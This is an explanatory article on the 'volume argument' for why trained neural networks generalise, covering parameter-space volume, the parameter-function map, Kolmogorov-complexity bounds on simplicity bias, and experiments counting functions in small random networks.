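# Simplicity priors and parameter-space volume: why trained networks find simple functions

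## What is the volume argument?

The volume argument is a proposed explanation of why artificial neural networks trained on a limited set of examples usually give good answers on new ones. Many different settings of a network's adjustable numbers make it compute the same function, and some functions have vastly more settings than others. According to the argument, the functions with the most settings are mostly simple, and training tends to end at them because so many settings produce them. The patterns people want networks to learn are often simple too, so a network that computes a simple function has a fair chance of being right about new data. Versions of the idea go back to the 1990s, and in 2026 researchers still disagree about how much it explains.

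### Weights, functions and training

A neural network is a formula with many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. The input is a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image. Each unit of the network multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results and applies a simple rule to the sum, such as replacing negative sums with zero. The outputs of one layer of units become the inputs of the next, and the last layer gives the answer, such as the label "cat". One full setting of the weights is a point in parameter space, which has one dimension for each weight.

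A network with fixed weights gives one output for each input, and this mapping from inputs to outputs is the function the network computes. Training starts from random weights and adjusts them to reduce the error on a set of examples with known answers. The standard method, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), does this in many small steps, each based on a small batch of examples.

People train a network to have low error on the training examples so that it will also have low error on new examples from the same source. A network generalises if it does well on new examples, and has overfitted if it fits the training examples but does badly on new ones.

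### Why large networks were expected to overfit

Statistical learning theory, the standard mathematical treatment of generalisation, ties it to the capacity of a model class, which is roughly how flexibly its functions can match any set of labels. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) explains that if the capacity is low and there are enough examples, training error and true error are probably close for every function in the class at once, and therefore for whichever function the learner picks. A class that can match any labels has no such guarantee. The learner could have fit the data perfectly whatever they were, so a perfect fit is no evidence that it has found a real pattern.

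Networks with more weights than training examples are in that position. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016) showed this experimentally with an image classifier that had 1,649,402 weights, about 33 for each of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes. With the true labels, the network reached 100% accuracy in training and 85.75% on test images, without any of the usual methods for preventing overfitting. With random training labels, the same network again reached 100% in training, but its test accuracy fell to 9.78%, about what guessing would give.

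The network can memorise noise, yet it generalises when trained on real data, even though other parameter settings fit the same data and generalise badly. In *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations*, Huang, Emam and colleagues (2019) found such settings by adding a term to the training objective that rewards wrong answers on a separate set of images. On photographs of house numbers, ordinary training produced a network with 97.1% test accuracy, while training with the added term produced one with 28.2%. Both networks fitted the original training set perfectly. On a smaller problem, the team found bad settings close to every point they checked along the path of ordinary training.

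In *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023) describe the puzzle in terms of functions. Suppose a network has fitted its training set and there are 10,000 test images in ten classes. The test images can be labelled in 10^10,000 ways, all compatible with a perfect fit to the training set. Nearly all of these labellings are useless, but a sufficiently flexible network can compute most of them. The puzzle is why training arrives at one of the few good ones.

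None of this contradicts the classical theory. As Sterkenburg and colleagues point out, the theory states when good generalisation is guaranteed, and a learner without a guarantee may still do well. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, goes further and denies that the phenomenon calls for new theory. Older results already cope with enormous sets of functions, provided that one fixes in advance a prior, meaning a weighting that favours some functions over others. For a function h with prior probability P(h) and training error R̂(h) on n examples, the true error R(h) satisfies, with probability at least 1 − δ,

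$$R(h) \le \hat R(h) + \sqrt{\frac{\ln\frac{1}{P(h)} + \ln\frac{1}{\delta}}{2n}}$$

The number of available functions does not appear in this bound. With 50,000 examples and δ = 0.01, a function with prior probability 2^−100 has a true error at most 2.7 percentage points above its training error. If the prior is instead spread evenly over all 10^60,000 functions that assign one of ten labels to each of 60,000 images, the bound allows a gap of more than 100 points, which makes it useless. The bound does not explain why a network behaves as if it had a helpful prior when nobody deliberately built one in. According to the volume argument, the architecture supplies that prior.

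The puzzle is greatest for networks like these image classifiers, which have more weights than data. Wilson notes that many large language models do not.

### Volume, prior and posterior

The parameter-function map takes each setting of a network's weights to the function the network computes with those weights. The term comes from *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis, 2018). Many settings map to the same function. For example, in a network whose units replace negative sums with zero, doubling all the weights going into a unit and halving the weights coming out of it changes no output.

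The volume of a function is the share of parameter space whose settings compute it. Written as an integral over weight settings θ,

$$P(f) = \int \mathbf{1}[f_\theta = f]\; p(\theta)\, d\theta$$

Here p(θ) is a probability distribution over weights, f_θ is the function the network computes with weights θ, and the bracket is 1 where f_θ equals f and 0 elsewhere. P(f) is therefore the probability that weights drawn at random from p(θ) compute f. This makes P(f) the network's prior over functions, so "volume" and "prior probability" refer to the same quantity.

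P(f) depends on the choice of p(θ). Parameter space is infinite, so a function's share of it is undefined until someone picks a distribution, such as a bell curve around zero or an even spread over a box. P(f) also depends on which inputs the table of outputs covers. If the table covered all conceivable images, the slightest change of weights would probably flip some label, so each exact function would have almost no volume. Researchers therefore compare only the final labels on a finite list of inputs, often the training and test images together.

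Training data S then rule some functions out. The posterior keeps the functions that fit and rescales their probabilities to sum to one:

$$P(f \mid S) = \frac{P(f)}{P(S)} \ \text{ if } f \text{ fits } S, \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise}$$

P(S) is the total volume of all the functions that fit the training data, or the chance that a single random draw of weights fits it. A procedure called guess and check draws weights at random until a draw makes no mistakes on the training set. It returns each function with exactly its posterior probability and takes 1/P(S) draws on average. For a large training set, that is too many draws to be practical, which is one reason people train with gradients.

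### The argument in four steps

1. Volumes differ enormously. Some functions take up many orders of magnitude more of parameter space than others.
2. Large volumes belong to simple functions, those with short descriptions.
3. Training picks functions roughly in proportion to their volume, among those that fit the training data.
4. Real tasks have simple solutions, so a simple function that fits the training examples tends to be right about new ones.

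In a space with many dimensions, small differences in width produce enormous differences in volume. If one region of a plane is 1% wider than another in every direction, its area is about 2% larger. In the parameter space of one network that Huang and colleagues used, which had 269,722 weights, a region 1% wider in every direction has more than 10^1,165 times the volume. For the house-number networks, they estimated that the low-error regions around good solutions were at least 10,000 orders of magnitude larger than those around bad ones.

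Each step of the argument can fail on its own. For example, a model could have one binary weight for every possible input, used only to store the answer for that input. This model can express every function, but each function has exactly one weight setting, so all volumes are equal and fitting the training set gives no information about any other input.

Uneven volumes would not be enough either, because the largest could belong to a complex function. A general bound on probability in terms of complexity makes this unlikely for maps that are themselves simple, but Valle Pérez and colleagues say it does not prove that a given map has uneven volumes. A preference for simple functions can also be too weak. The number of functions grows exponentially with their complexity, so if the prior does not fall about as fast, complex functions dominate because there are so many more of them.

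SGD starts at one point and follows slopes downhill, so it need not sample the well-fitting region evenly. Valle Pérez and colleagues introduced the informal assumption that it comes close to doing so. A preference for simple functions also doesn't help on a task with no simple solution, such as predicting random labels.

### A network with 27 settings

A single unit with two inputs, x1 and x2, each 0 or 1, is small enough to work out completely. It outputs 1 if w1x1 + w2x2 + b exceeds 0, and otherwise 0. Let the weights w1, w2 and b each be −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, which makes 27 equally likely settings. There are four possible inputs, so there are 16 possible functions from these inputs to 0 or 1.

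When b is −1, the sum exceeds 0 only if both inputs and both other weights are 1, so one setting computes AND and the other eight compute "always 0". When b is 0, the four settings in which neither w1 nor w2 is positive also compute "always 0". When b is 1, the unit always fires unless w1 or w2 is negative.

| b | "always 0" | "always 1" | Functions with one setting each |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 8 | 0 | AND |
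| 0 | 4 | 0 | x1; x2; OR; x1 and not x2; x2 and not x1 |
| 1 | 0 | 4 | NOR; not x1; not x2; x1 or not x2; x2 or not x1 |
| Total | 12 | 4 | 11 functions |

"Always 0" therefore has a volume of 12/27, or 44%, and "always 1" has 4/27, or 15%. Eleven other functions have 1/27 each. The remaining three have a volume of 0: XOR (exactly one input is 1), XNOR (both inputs are equal) and NAND (not both are 1). NAND is missing only because the choice of weights is coarse, since w1 = w2 = −1 and b = 1.5 would produce it. No weights can produce XOR or XNOR. For XOR, w1 + b and w2 + b must both be above 0, so their sum, w1 + w2 + 2b, must be too. Since b must also be at most 0, w1 + w2 + b is above 0 as well, and the unit gives 1 on (1,1), where XOR gives 0.

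Suppose the training data consist of two examples, in which (0,0) gives 0 and (1,0) gives 0. The first example rules out all nine settings with b = 1, and the second rules out the three with b = 0 and w1 = 1. The remaining fifteen settings compute four functions. Twelve compute "always 0", and AND, x2, and "x2 and not x1" have one each. The posterior probability of "always 0" is therefore 12/15, or 80%. If the four fitting functions were equally likely, it would be 25%. The training data are the same in both cases and don't include the inputs (0,1) and (1,1), so the difference comes entirely from the volumes.

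That difference helps on some tasks and hurts on others. Guess and check finds the true rule four times in five if the rule is "always 0", but only one time in fifteen if it is AND, which is worse than choosing evenly among the four rules.

The difference in counts between "always 0" and "always 1" is an artifact of the strict inequality, which makes the unit output 0 when the sum is exactly 0. If the unit output 1 in that case, the two counts would swap. With continuous weights, exact ties almost never happen, so the two functions would have equal volume. The example also doesn't show a fine-grained preference for simplicity, since "x1" and "x1 and not x2" get one setting each, although "x1" is simpler.

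Functions still occupy unequal volumes when the weights are continuous. In *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy*, Mingard, Skalse and colleagues (2019) considered a single unit with n inputs and no bias term, whose weights are drawn from a distribution symmetric around zero in each coordinate. They proved that the number of input patterns on which the unit outputs 1 is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2^n − 1. With seven inputs, the function "always 0" therefore gets 1/128 of the volume, while the seven functions that output 1 on exactly one input pattern share another 1/128. Far more functions share each 1/128 in the middle of the range.

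### Where the idea came from

The link between volume and simplicity is older than modern deep learning. In 1994 Hochreiter and Schmidhuber, in *Simplifying Neural Nets by Discovering Flat Minima*, described a method that searches for flat minima, large connected regions of parameter space in which the error stays small. Weights in such a region can be specified with low precision, and so with fewer bits, and they argued that networks needing fewer bits should overfit less. They did not claim that ordinary training finds these regions without such a method.

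Wu, Zhu and E (2017) make that claim in *Towards Understanding Generalization of Deep Learning*. They asked why training from random starting weights almost never ends at bad solutions, which they had shown to exist by adding misleading data to the training set. Gradient descent without random batches reached 97.75% test accuracy on one digit-recognition network, nearly as high as SGD's 98.52%, so they ruled out the randomness of SGD as the main cause. They conjectured that the basins of attraction of good solutions fill nearly all of parameter space. A basin of attraction is the set of starting points from which training ends at a given solution. It differs from the set of weights that compute a given function, though one would expect the two to be related.

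Valle Pérez and colleagues found the conjecture appealing but incomplete, because it did not explain why basins would differ so much in size. They looked at functions instead of regions of parameter space, and proposed that simple functions, those with short descriptions, have large volumes and that real data mostly come from such functions.

The name "volume hypothesis" comes from *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*, which Chiang, Ni and colleagues presented in 2023. They used guess and check to train a network of more than 10,000 weights on two-class image problems with 2 to 32 training examples. They reported test accuracy similar to that of SGD and concluded that volume alone could account for generalisation when data are scarce, though later tests have disputed this finding.

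*Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) defines the volume hypothesis as the claim that, among weights with zero training error, those that generalise well occupy a large volume. The definition does not involve simplicity, but Pakman and colleagues regard the claim as a consequence of simplicity bias. They consider it a poor foundation by itself, because whether a function generalises well depends as much on the test data as on the network. Other authors use the same name for a claim about the volume of regions with low training error, regardless of performance on new data.

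## Why should large volumes belong to simple functions?

The usual reason for expecting large volumes to belong to simple functions comes from algorithmic information theory, which measures the information in an object by the length of the shortest program that produces it. The theory limits how large the volume of a complex function can be. Researchers have had to study particular kinds of random network to show that volumes are uneven in the first place.

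### Kolmogorov complexity and the coding theorem

The Kolmogorov complexity of an object, written K, is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it on a fixed universal machine (a computer that can run any program). A string of a million zeros has low complexity because a short program can print it. So do the first million binary digits of π, although they look random. A million coin flips almost certainly have a complexity close to a million bits, because there are too few short programs to produce most strings of that length. Fewer than one in 2^c strings of a given length has a program more than c bits shorter than the string itself. Switching to another universal machine changes K by at most a constant that is the same for every object.

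Now suppose the machine runs a random program, with each bit chosen by a coin flip. Mathematicians use machines on which no valid program is the beginning of another, so that a given program of length l comes up with probability 2^−l. The coding theorem, which Levin proved in 1974, concerns the probability P(x) that such a machine outputs x:

$$2^{-K(x)} \le P(x) \le 2^{-K(x)+O(1)}$$

O(1) stands for a constant that does not depend on x. The left-hand inequality holds because the shortest program for x already contributes 2^−K(x). The less obvious right-hand inequality means that all the longer programs for x together raise its probability by at most a constant factor. An output that is 10 bits more complex than another is therefore about a thousand times less likely.

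*Input–output maps are strongly biased towards simple outputs* (Dingle, Camargo and Louis, 2018) lists the obstacles to using this theorem outside pure mathematics. No program can compute K in general, the constants are unknown, and most maps in science and engineering are not universal machines. A neural network isn't one either, since it gives an answer for every weight setting and cannot run arbitrary programs. Dingle and colleagues therefore used only the theorem's upper bound, a weaker result that holds for any map a computer can evaluate.

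### From a large volume to a short description

On a real computer, each weight has a limited number of digits, so a setting of all the weights is a string of n bits, and there are 2^n possible settings. The argument assumes that all settings are equally likely, though it also works for other distributions that have short descriptions.

1. Write a program that goes through all 2^n settings, works out the table of outputs for each, and counts how often each table occurs. It produces a list of every function f with its volume P(f). For a realistic network it would run for longer than the age of the universe, but K depends only on a program's length. This one needs only the architecture, the number n and a few instructions.
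2. Lay the functions end to end on a line from 0 to 1, and give each a stretch as long as its volume. A binary fraction that falls inside a function's stretch picks out that function, and a long stretch needs few digits. A standard method, Shannon–Fano–Elias coding, uses about 1 − log2 P(f) bits.
3. Join the program to the code for f. Together they produce f, so K(f) can't be greater than their combined length.

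$$K(f) \le \log_2\frac{1}{P(f)} + K(\text{map}) + O(1)$$

K(map) is the number of bits needed to describe the architecture and n. Rearranging gives the limit on volume:

$$P(f) \le 2^{-K(f)+K(\text{map})+O(1)}$$

The trick works because a complete list can have a much shorter description than most of its entries.

A yes-or-no function of 14 binary inputs has a table of 2^14 = 16,384 entries, and most such tables have a complexity of about that many bits. If the program in step 1, including the architecture, takes 1,000 bits, then a function with a volume of 2^−2,000 has a complexity of at most about 3,000 bits, less than a fifth of the typical figure. With the same program, a function with a complexity of 16,000 bits has a volume of at most about 2^−15,000.

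With seven inputs, the same calculation gives no useful limit. The table has 128 entries, so a program of little more than 128 bits can print any function outright. The 1,000 bits of overhead are much larger than that, and the limit on each volume comes out above 1. The strict bound is therefore uninformative for small networks, which are the ones whose functions researchers can count. Mingard and colleagues acknowledged in their 2019 work on single units that the proof covers only large complexities, and that theorists do not fully understand why the bound also works for small systems.

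If the table lists labels for 10,000 photographs, the program must also contain the photographs, so the bound applies to the complexity of the labels given the photographs.

### The bound in practice

To get something they could compare with data, Dingle and colleagues replaced K with a computable stand-in and absorbed the unknown constants into two numbers, a and b:

$$P(f) \lesssim 2^{-a\tilde K(f)+b}$$

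(They write b with the opposite sign.) K̃ is usually Lempel-Ziv complexity, which is the number of distinct patterns found when reading the table of outputs as a string, multiplied by the logarithm of the string's length. Both a and b depend on the map, not on the individual function.

The slope a comes from the number of possible outputs, N. The bound should fall to about 1/N for the most complex output, and with b = 0 this gives

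$$a \approx \frac{\log_2 N}{\max \tilde K}$$

The default guess for b is zero, and a small sample of random draws can improve on it. Dingle and colleagues estimated slopes of 0.32 for RNA folding, 0.31 for a model of the body's daily clock, 0.60 for a model of financial trading and 0.13 for a model of plant growth.

Suppose a network with seven binary inputs can compute all 2^128 functions, and the most complex function has a score of 160. Then a is 128/160, or 0.8. The function "always 0" has a score of log2 128 = 7, so with b = 0 its volume is at most 2^−5.6, or about one in 49. A function with a score of 35 gets at most 2^−28, or about one in 270 million, and one with a score of 70 gets at most 2^−56. This calculation doesn't use the number of weights. Valle Pérez and colleagues inferred that once a network is large enough to compute every function, adding weights should hardly change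 the volumes.

Dingle and colleagues set five conditions for the practical bound:

- The map must be simple, so that describing it takes far fewer bits than describing a typical output.
- There must be many more inputs than outputs, or the probabilities would have little room to differ.
- There must be many possible outputs.
- The map must be nonlinear, because linear maps do not favour any output.
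- Few outputs may be pseudorandom, like the digits of π, since a compression method would wrongly rate them as complex.

Valle Pérez and colleagues checked these conditions for neural networks. The description of the architecture grows only with the logarithm of the number of inputs, while the table of outputs doubles with each extra binary input. Networks are nonlinear and normally have far more weight settings than functions they can compute. The condition on pseudorandom outputs is the least understood, though Valle Pérez and colleagues found no function in their samples that was both likely and complex by the Lempel-Ziv measure.

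A map that breaks the first condition can be strongly biased without favoring simple outputs. Dingle and colleagues took a 32 × 32 grid of numbers, each randomly set to 1 or −1, and used it to turn 32 input bits into 32 output bits. Each output bit recorded whether a weighted sum of the input bits was negative. Fewer than 0.1% of the outputs accounted for more than half of the inputs, but the likely outputs were no simpler than the unlikely ones. Writing down the grid takes 1,024 bits, compared with 32 for an output, so the details of the grid determined which outputs were common. When the team built grids by repeatedly shifting a single row, simple outputs became more likely only if that row was simple.

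A trained network can have millions of intricate weights without breaking the condition, because in the volume argument the weights are the random inputs and only the architecture belongs to the map. The formula looks like a layer of a neural network, but it breaks the condition because its grid is a fixed part of the map and only the 32 bits are random inputs.

### Likely functions are simple, but simple functions may be unlikely

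The bound is consistent with a map that has no bias. If we add weights that do nothing to the earlier model with one binary weight for each possible input, there are many more settings than functions, yet all functions still have equal volume. With 128 inputs, each function has a volume of 2^−128. The bound allows this because no table of 128 entries has a complexity much above 128 bits.

A simple function can also have a tiny volume. A network that could compute only "always 0" and "always 1" would satisfy the bound, even though every other simple function would have zero volume. Less extreme cases occur in nature. *Generic predictions of output probability based on complexities of inputs and outputs* (Dingle, Valle Pérez and Louis, 2019) compares two folded shapes of a 15-letter RNA strand. Both had an estimated complexity of 21.4 bits, but random sequences produced one about 560 times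 as often as the other. The rarer shape contains several isolated bonds, which are hard to form.

The same paper has a partial remedy, a statistical lower bound. Consider any weight setting w that computes f. One way to describe w is to describe f and then give the position of w in the list of settings that compute f. The list has P(f) × 2^n entries, so

$$K(w) \le K(f) + n - \log_2\frac{1}{P(f)} + O(1)$$

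Suppose the volume of f is Δ bits below the upper bound, or 2^−Δ times the largest value allowed. Then, apart from constants, log2(1/P(f)) equals K(f) + Δ, and every setting w that computes f has K(w) at most n − Δ, so it can be compressed by at least Δ bits. Few settings are that compressible, so all the functions Δ or more bits below the bound together occupy, ignoring a constant factor, at most about 2^(−Δ+1) of the total volume, which is 0.2% for Δ = 10.

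So a random draw of weights will nearly always produce a function whose volume is close to the upper bound, at least on a logarithmic scale. But the result limits only the total volume of the functions far below the bound. There can still be an enormous number of them, and any particular simple function may be one. The result also doesn't prove a bias toward simple functions, because the model with one weight per input satisfies the lower bound too. Nearly all of that model's functions are complex and lie close to the upper bound, while its few simple functions lie far below it and together have almost no volume.

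### Weights that a function leaves free

A more direct explanation starts with how much a function constrains the weights. In the earlier example with 27 settings, AND required a specific value for each of the three weights, so only one setting produced it, while "always 0" constrained them much less, so twelve settings produced it.

More generally, suppose that a network computes f whenever k particular weights are each correct to c bits, whatever values the other weights take. The chance that random weights meet these requirements is

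$$P(f) \approx 2^{-kc}$$

If f fixes ten weights to three bits each, its volume is 2^−30, about one in a billion. This holds whether the network has a hundred weights or a hundred million, because a weight that doesn't matter contributes a factor of 1. A function that fixes twenty weights to three bits each has a volume of 2^−60. The kc bits also describe f, if one knows the architecture and which weights matter. In this picture a short description implies a large volume, which the coding bound does not establish. But the description has to be in terms of the network's weights, and some functions with very short programs need a great many weights.

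Mingard and colleagues made the idea more exact for a single unit, where the weight settings that compute a given function form a cone bounded by linear conditions such as "w1 + w2 must exceed w3". They found that complex functions typically need more conditions than simple ones, and conjectured that more complex conditions go with smaller volumes. In *Characterising the Inductive Biases of Neural Networks on Boolean Data* (2025), Mingard, Seier and colleagues studied two-layer networks with discrete weights that correspond one-to-one to logical formulas of a standard type, an OR of several ANDs, so the weights are equivalent to a written description of the function.

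The formula 2^−kc is too crude for ordinary networks, because the remaining weights are seldom free to take any value. In a fully connected network, every unit feeds every unit in the next layer, and a weight drawn from a bell curve is almost never exactly zero, so spare units add noise to the sums that determine the output. If m spare units must each have an outgoing weight that is zero to c bits of precision, the volume is multiplied by a further 2^−mc. But some units have no effect whatever their outgoing weights are, because they replace negative sums with zero and their sums are negative for every input.

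On the other hand, a network can implement the same small circuit in many places. A layer of 1,000 units has 999,000 ways to place a circuit that uses two units with different roles. If the corresponding regions of parameter space hardly overlap, their total volume is almost a million times that of a single region, a gain of about 20 bits.

Weights also constrain one another. Multiplying all the weights of a unit without a bias term by the same positive number leaves its yes-or-no outputs unchanged, so those outputs depend on the ratios between the weights, not on each weight's digits separately. Which effect is stronger depends on the architecture and the distribution of the weights, and the formula cannot determine it.

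### Random networks with a proven bias

Mingard and colleagues showed that for a single unit with n binary inputs and no bias term, every count of 1s from 0 to 2^n − 1 is equally likely. To prove this, we can draw the sizes of the weights first and then their signs. For any fixed sizes, each of the 2^n possible sign patterns gives a different number of inputs on which the unit outputs 1. There are also 2^n possible counts, so each count occurs for exactly one sign pattern. Since all sign patterns are equally likely, all counts are too.

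One can check this by hand with two inputs. Suppose w1 has size 1 and w2 has size 2. If both weights are negative, the unit never outputs 1. If only w1 is positive, it outputs 1 on one input, (1,0). If only w2 is positive, it outputs 1 on two inputs, (0,1) and (1,1). If both are positive, it outputs 1 on three.

If a function of seven inputs were instead chosen uniformly at random from all 2^128, the number of 1s in its table would almost always be between 47 and 81, and "always 0" would have a probability of 2^−128, compared with 2^−7 for the random unit.

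Tables with very few or very many 1s also have short logical formulas, because one can simply list the exceptions. Mingard and colleagues used this to prove that the probability of a function whose shortest formula has at least k connectives (ANDs and ORs) is below

$$1 - \frac{k}{n\,2^n}$$

With seven inputs, the unit therefore has at least an 11% chance of computing a function that can be written with fewer than 100 connectives. For a function chosen uniformly at random, the chance is around 2^−28, by the paper's rough estimate. The 11% bound is modest, but it proves that a bias exists, which the coding argument does not.

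The theorem covers only how far the table is from an even split of 0s and 1s, so it does not explain a preference for simple functions that have an even split, such as "x1". Among functions with the same number of 1s, Mingard and colleagues often saw a further preference for simple ones, but they did not prove it, and its strength depended on the distribution of the weights.

In networks with several layers, adding layers of ReLU units, which replace negative sums with zero, provably makes the average function more lopsided. The proof assumes that the layers are infinitely wide and, if the units have bias terms, that either the bias terms vary enough or the network already has enough layers. With very many layers, the functions "always 0" and "always 1" take up almost all of the parameter-space volume.

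Fink (2026), in *Deep-layered machines have a built-in Occam's razor*, calculated the effect of depth exactly for a related system. Each node computes a Boolean function of all the nodes in the layer below, chosen evenly from all possible Boolean functions, including ones that no single neuron could compute. With two inputs and two nodes in each layer below the output, the 16 possible functions have these volumes:

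| Function | 1 layer | 2 layers | 3 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Always 0" and "always 1", each | 6.3% | 16.6% | 24.9% | 31.2% |
| The eight with one or three 1s, such as AND and OR, each | 6.3% | 5.3% | 4.0% | 3.0% |
| The six with two 1s, such as x1 and XOR, each | 6.3% | 4.1% | 3.0% | 2.3% |

Every function has the same volume at the start, and the bias comes entirely from stacking layers. If all the nodes of a layer give the same outputs for two different inputs, no later layer can give different outputs for them, so the difference is permanently lost. Fink conjectures that repeated irreversible steps such as these produce a bias towards simplicity in many systems, which would help explain why maps are biased at all. Simplicity here again means lopsidedness, and XOR has exactly the same volume as x1.

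With more inputs, the volumes of the non-constant functions first develop a steep exponential bias towards simple tables as depth increases. Later, the two constant functions take up nearly all the volume. For k inputs, this happens at a critical depth of about 2^k layers. Fink's *Exact distribution of the output of a deep-layered machine* (2026) finds that the bias is greatest at this depth.

Other theorems concern how easily a change of input changes the answer. De Palma, Kiani and Lloyd (2018), in *Random deep neural networks are biased towards simple functions*, considered very wide ReLU networks with bell-curve weights that sort strings of n bits into two classes. They proved that the nearest string with a different classification is on average at least

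$$\sqrt{\frac{n}{2\pi \ln n}}$$

bit flips away. That comes to about 5 flips for strings of 1,000 bits and 13 for strings of 10,000. If one flips bits at random instead of choosing the most effective ones, the number needed grows in proportion to n. In simulations with two hidden layers it was about n/3, or some 330 flips for a string of 1,000 bits. For a classifier chosen evenly from all possible ones, the nearest differently classified string is one flip away, and random flipping takes two flips on average.

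This happens because one flip changes the network's output, before it becomes a yes or no, by only about 1/√n of its typical size. The changes from random flips partly cancel, so it takes a number of flips proportional to n for them to add up to that typical size. The proof treats the output as a Gaussian process, meaning the outputs for any set of inputs jointly follow a bell curve. This is exact only for infinitely wide layers, though the experiments agreed with it for strings of about 100 bits or more.

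Insensitivity to small changes is a narrower property than having a short description. De Palma and colleagues point out that parity (whether the number of 1s in the input is odd) has a very short program but changes its output whenever a single bit flips, so its volume is exponentially small in n.

Not every random network favors lopsided functions. If a single unit has no bias term and its inputs are −1 and 1 instead of 0 and 1, flipping the sign of every input flips the sign of the sum, so the unit outputs 1 on exactly half of the inputs, barring ties. Mingard and colleagues found that adding layers or bias terms quickly restores the preference for lopsided functions.

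A more serious exception is networks with widely spread weights and units that use tanh, a smooth S-shaped curve. In what physicists call the chaotic regime, small differences between inputs grow from layer to layer. De Palma and colleagues' result still holds for such networks as n grows, but the distance to the nearest differently classified string can shrink exponentially with the number of layers. An earlier report had described networks in which all functions have almost equal volumes. Mingard and colleagues traced this to weight distributions deep in the chaotic regime, and thought ReLU networks most likely cannot behave this way.

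## How simple are networks with random weights?

The theorems about random networks concern single units, infinitely wide layers or lopsided tables of outputs. Researchers have estimated volumes for ordinary networks with several layers by drawing random weights many times and counting how often each function comes up. This method only works if the same functions recur, so the clearest results come from very small tasks.

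### Counting functions of seven inputs

Valle Pérez and colleagues used a network with seven inputs, each 0 or 1, two hidden layers of 40 ReLU units, and one yes-or-no output. It has about 2,000 weights, and they checked that it can compute almost all of the 2^128 (about 3 × 10^38) possible functions. They drew ten billion weight settings from one distribution and ten million from each of several others, including normal and uniform distributions. The overall pattern varied little between distributions.

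If all functions had the same volume, ten billion draws would almost certainly produce ten billion different functions. Instead, some functions came up again and again. Ranked from most to least frequent, they followed Zipf's law, a pattern best known from word counts, in which the second item is half as common as the first, the third a third as common, and so on:

$$P(r) = \frac{1}{r \ln N}, \qquad N = 2^{128}$$

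Here r is the rank. Since ln N is about 89, the formula gives the most common function 1.1% of the volume and the tenth most common 0.11%. It has no free parameters.

The counts cover only the top of this ranking. A function that appears once in ten billion draws has an estimated volume of 10^−10, and much rarer functions are unlikely to appear at all, so the counts span roughly eight orders of magnitude. Valle Pérez and colleagues estimated that volumes range over 39 orders of magnitude by extending the formula to the last of the 2^128 functions. According to the same formula, only about 110 million functions have volumes above 10^−10, and together they fill about a fifth of parameter space. The other four fifths would belong to functions expected to appear less than once in the sample, so the extrapolation covers most of the volume as well as nearly all of the functions.

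To compare volume with complexity, the team used 100 million draws and left out functions that appeared only once, because their true volumes could be far smaller than one in 100 million. All the frequent functions had low Lempel-Ziv complexity. They were also simple by other measures, such as the length of a short logical formula for the function and how often the output changes when one or two inputs flip.

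The networks may only favour tables with few 0s or few 1s, which are also simple. Valle Pérez and colleagues tested this by training a smaller network on rules with equal numbers of 0s and 1s. The error on the full table still tended to rise with the complexity of the rule. This is indirect evidence about the prior, since it comes from trained networks.

Some simple functions are still hard to find by drawing weights at random. In their 2023 work on the puzzle of generalisation, Mingard and colleagues considered a function of five inputs that outputs 1 exactly when the last two inputs are equal, so its truth table is the pattern 1001 repeated eight times. Few functions have a shorter description, but it did not appear once in 100 million draws.

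### From seven inputs to photographs

Valle Pérez and colleagues also looked for the bias in a larger network, a four-layer convolutional network, using 1,000 images from CIFAR-10. There are 2^1000 ways to sort 1,000 images into two groups, too many to estimate the probability of each labelling by counting how often it appears. Instead, they sampled 250 weight settings and calculated the probability of each resulting labelling from the Gaussian process for an infinitely wide version of the network.

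They measured complexity by the share of pictures whose label would change if the picture changed slightly. Labellings with a higher probability were simpler by this measure, and the correlation was strong, though all the probabilities were calculated rather than found by counting.

The team checked the approximation against counts from ten million draws of a fully connected network with about 1.2 million weights, using ten pictures of handwritten digits. The agreement was very good, though ten pictures have only 1,024 possible two-way labellings. With 1,000 pictures, the team could only compare two methods of approximating the Gaussian process probabilities. The logarithms of the results differed by less than about 10%. But for a labelling with a probability of 2^−300, a 10% error in the logarithm is 30 bits, or a factor of about a billion, so the trend is more credible than the individual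 values.

### Weakening the bias

ReLU networks have a bias towards simple functions under nearly any choice of weight distribution, so it is hard to show that this bias, and not some other property, is why they generalise. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2025), the published version of the 2023 work, Mingard, Rees and colleagues found a way to vary the strength of the bias.

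They replaced the ReLU units with tanh units in a network that again had seven inputs, with 10 layers of 40 units each. They drew the weights from a bell curve and varied its standard deviation from 1 to 8. When the weights of a tanh network are small, different inputs look more and more alike from layer to layer, which physicists call the ordered regime. When the weights are large, inputs look less and less alike, which is called the chaotic regime. In the limit of infinite width, depth and standard deviation, the outputs for different inputs become independent coin flips, so all functions have the same volume.

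Mingard and colleagues found from 100 million draws that the prior at spread 1 resembled that of a ReLU network, in that volume fell steeply as complexity increased. The fall became less steep as the spread grew, but changing the spread in a ReLU network had hardly any effect.

The team then trained networks with spreads of 1 and 8 on 64 of the 128 possible inputs until the networks made no mistakes on them, and tested them on the other 64. For each target function, the team trained from 1,000 random starting points, using a variant of SGD that concentrates on the examples the network gets wrong. There are 2^64 functions that fit the training data, and picking one uniformly at random gives an average error of 50% on the test inputs.

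On simple targets, the networks with spread 8 had much higher errors than those with spread 1. They tended to learn functions more complex than the target, while the networks with spread 1 most often learned simpler ones. Both did poorly on very complex targets, and the difference between them was smaller.

In another test, the networks trained on 100 of the 128 inputs. In 10,000 samples, networks with spread 8 found only solutions with a Lempel-Ziv complexity of about 70 or more, while networks with spread 1 found only solutions with a complexity of about 70 or less. Banning complex functions made little difference to the networks with spread 1 because they hardly ever learned such functions. For a learner that was equally likely to produce any allowed function, the error grew steadily as the limit on complexity rose.

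Similar effects appeared in fully connected tanh networks trained on 1,000 handwritten digits or 5,000 CIFAR-10 pictures. Larger spreads and more layers both increased errors on new pictures.

Changing the spread of the weights in these experiments changes both the prior and the starting point for training, and starting from large weights could affect how SGD behaves. But Mingard and colleagues predicted the main trends in the trained networks' complexity from the prior and the data, without modelling SGD, which suggests that the prior accounts for much of the difference.

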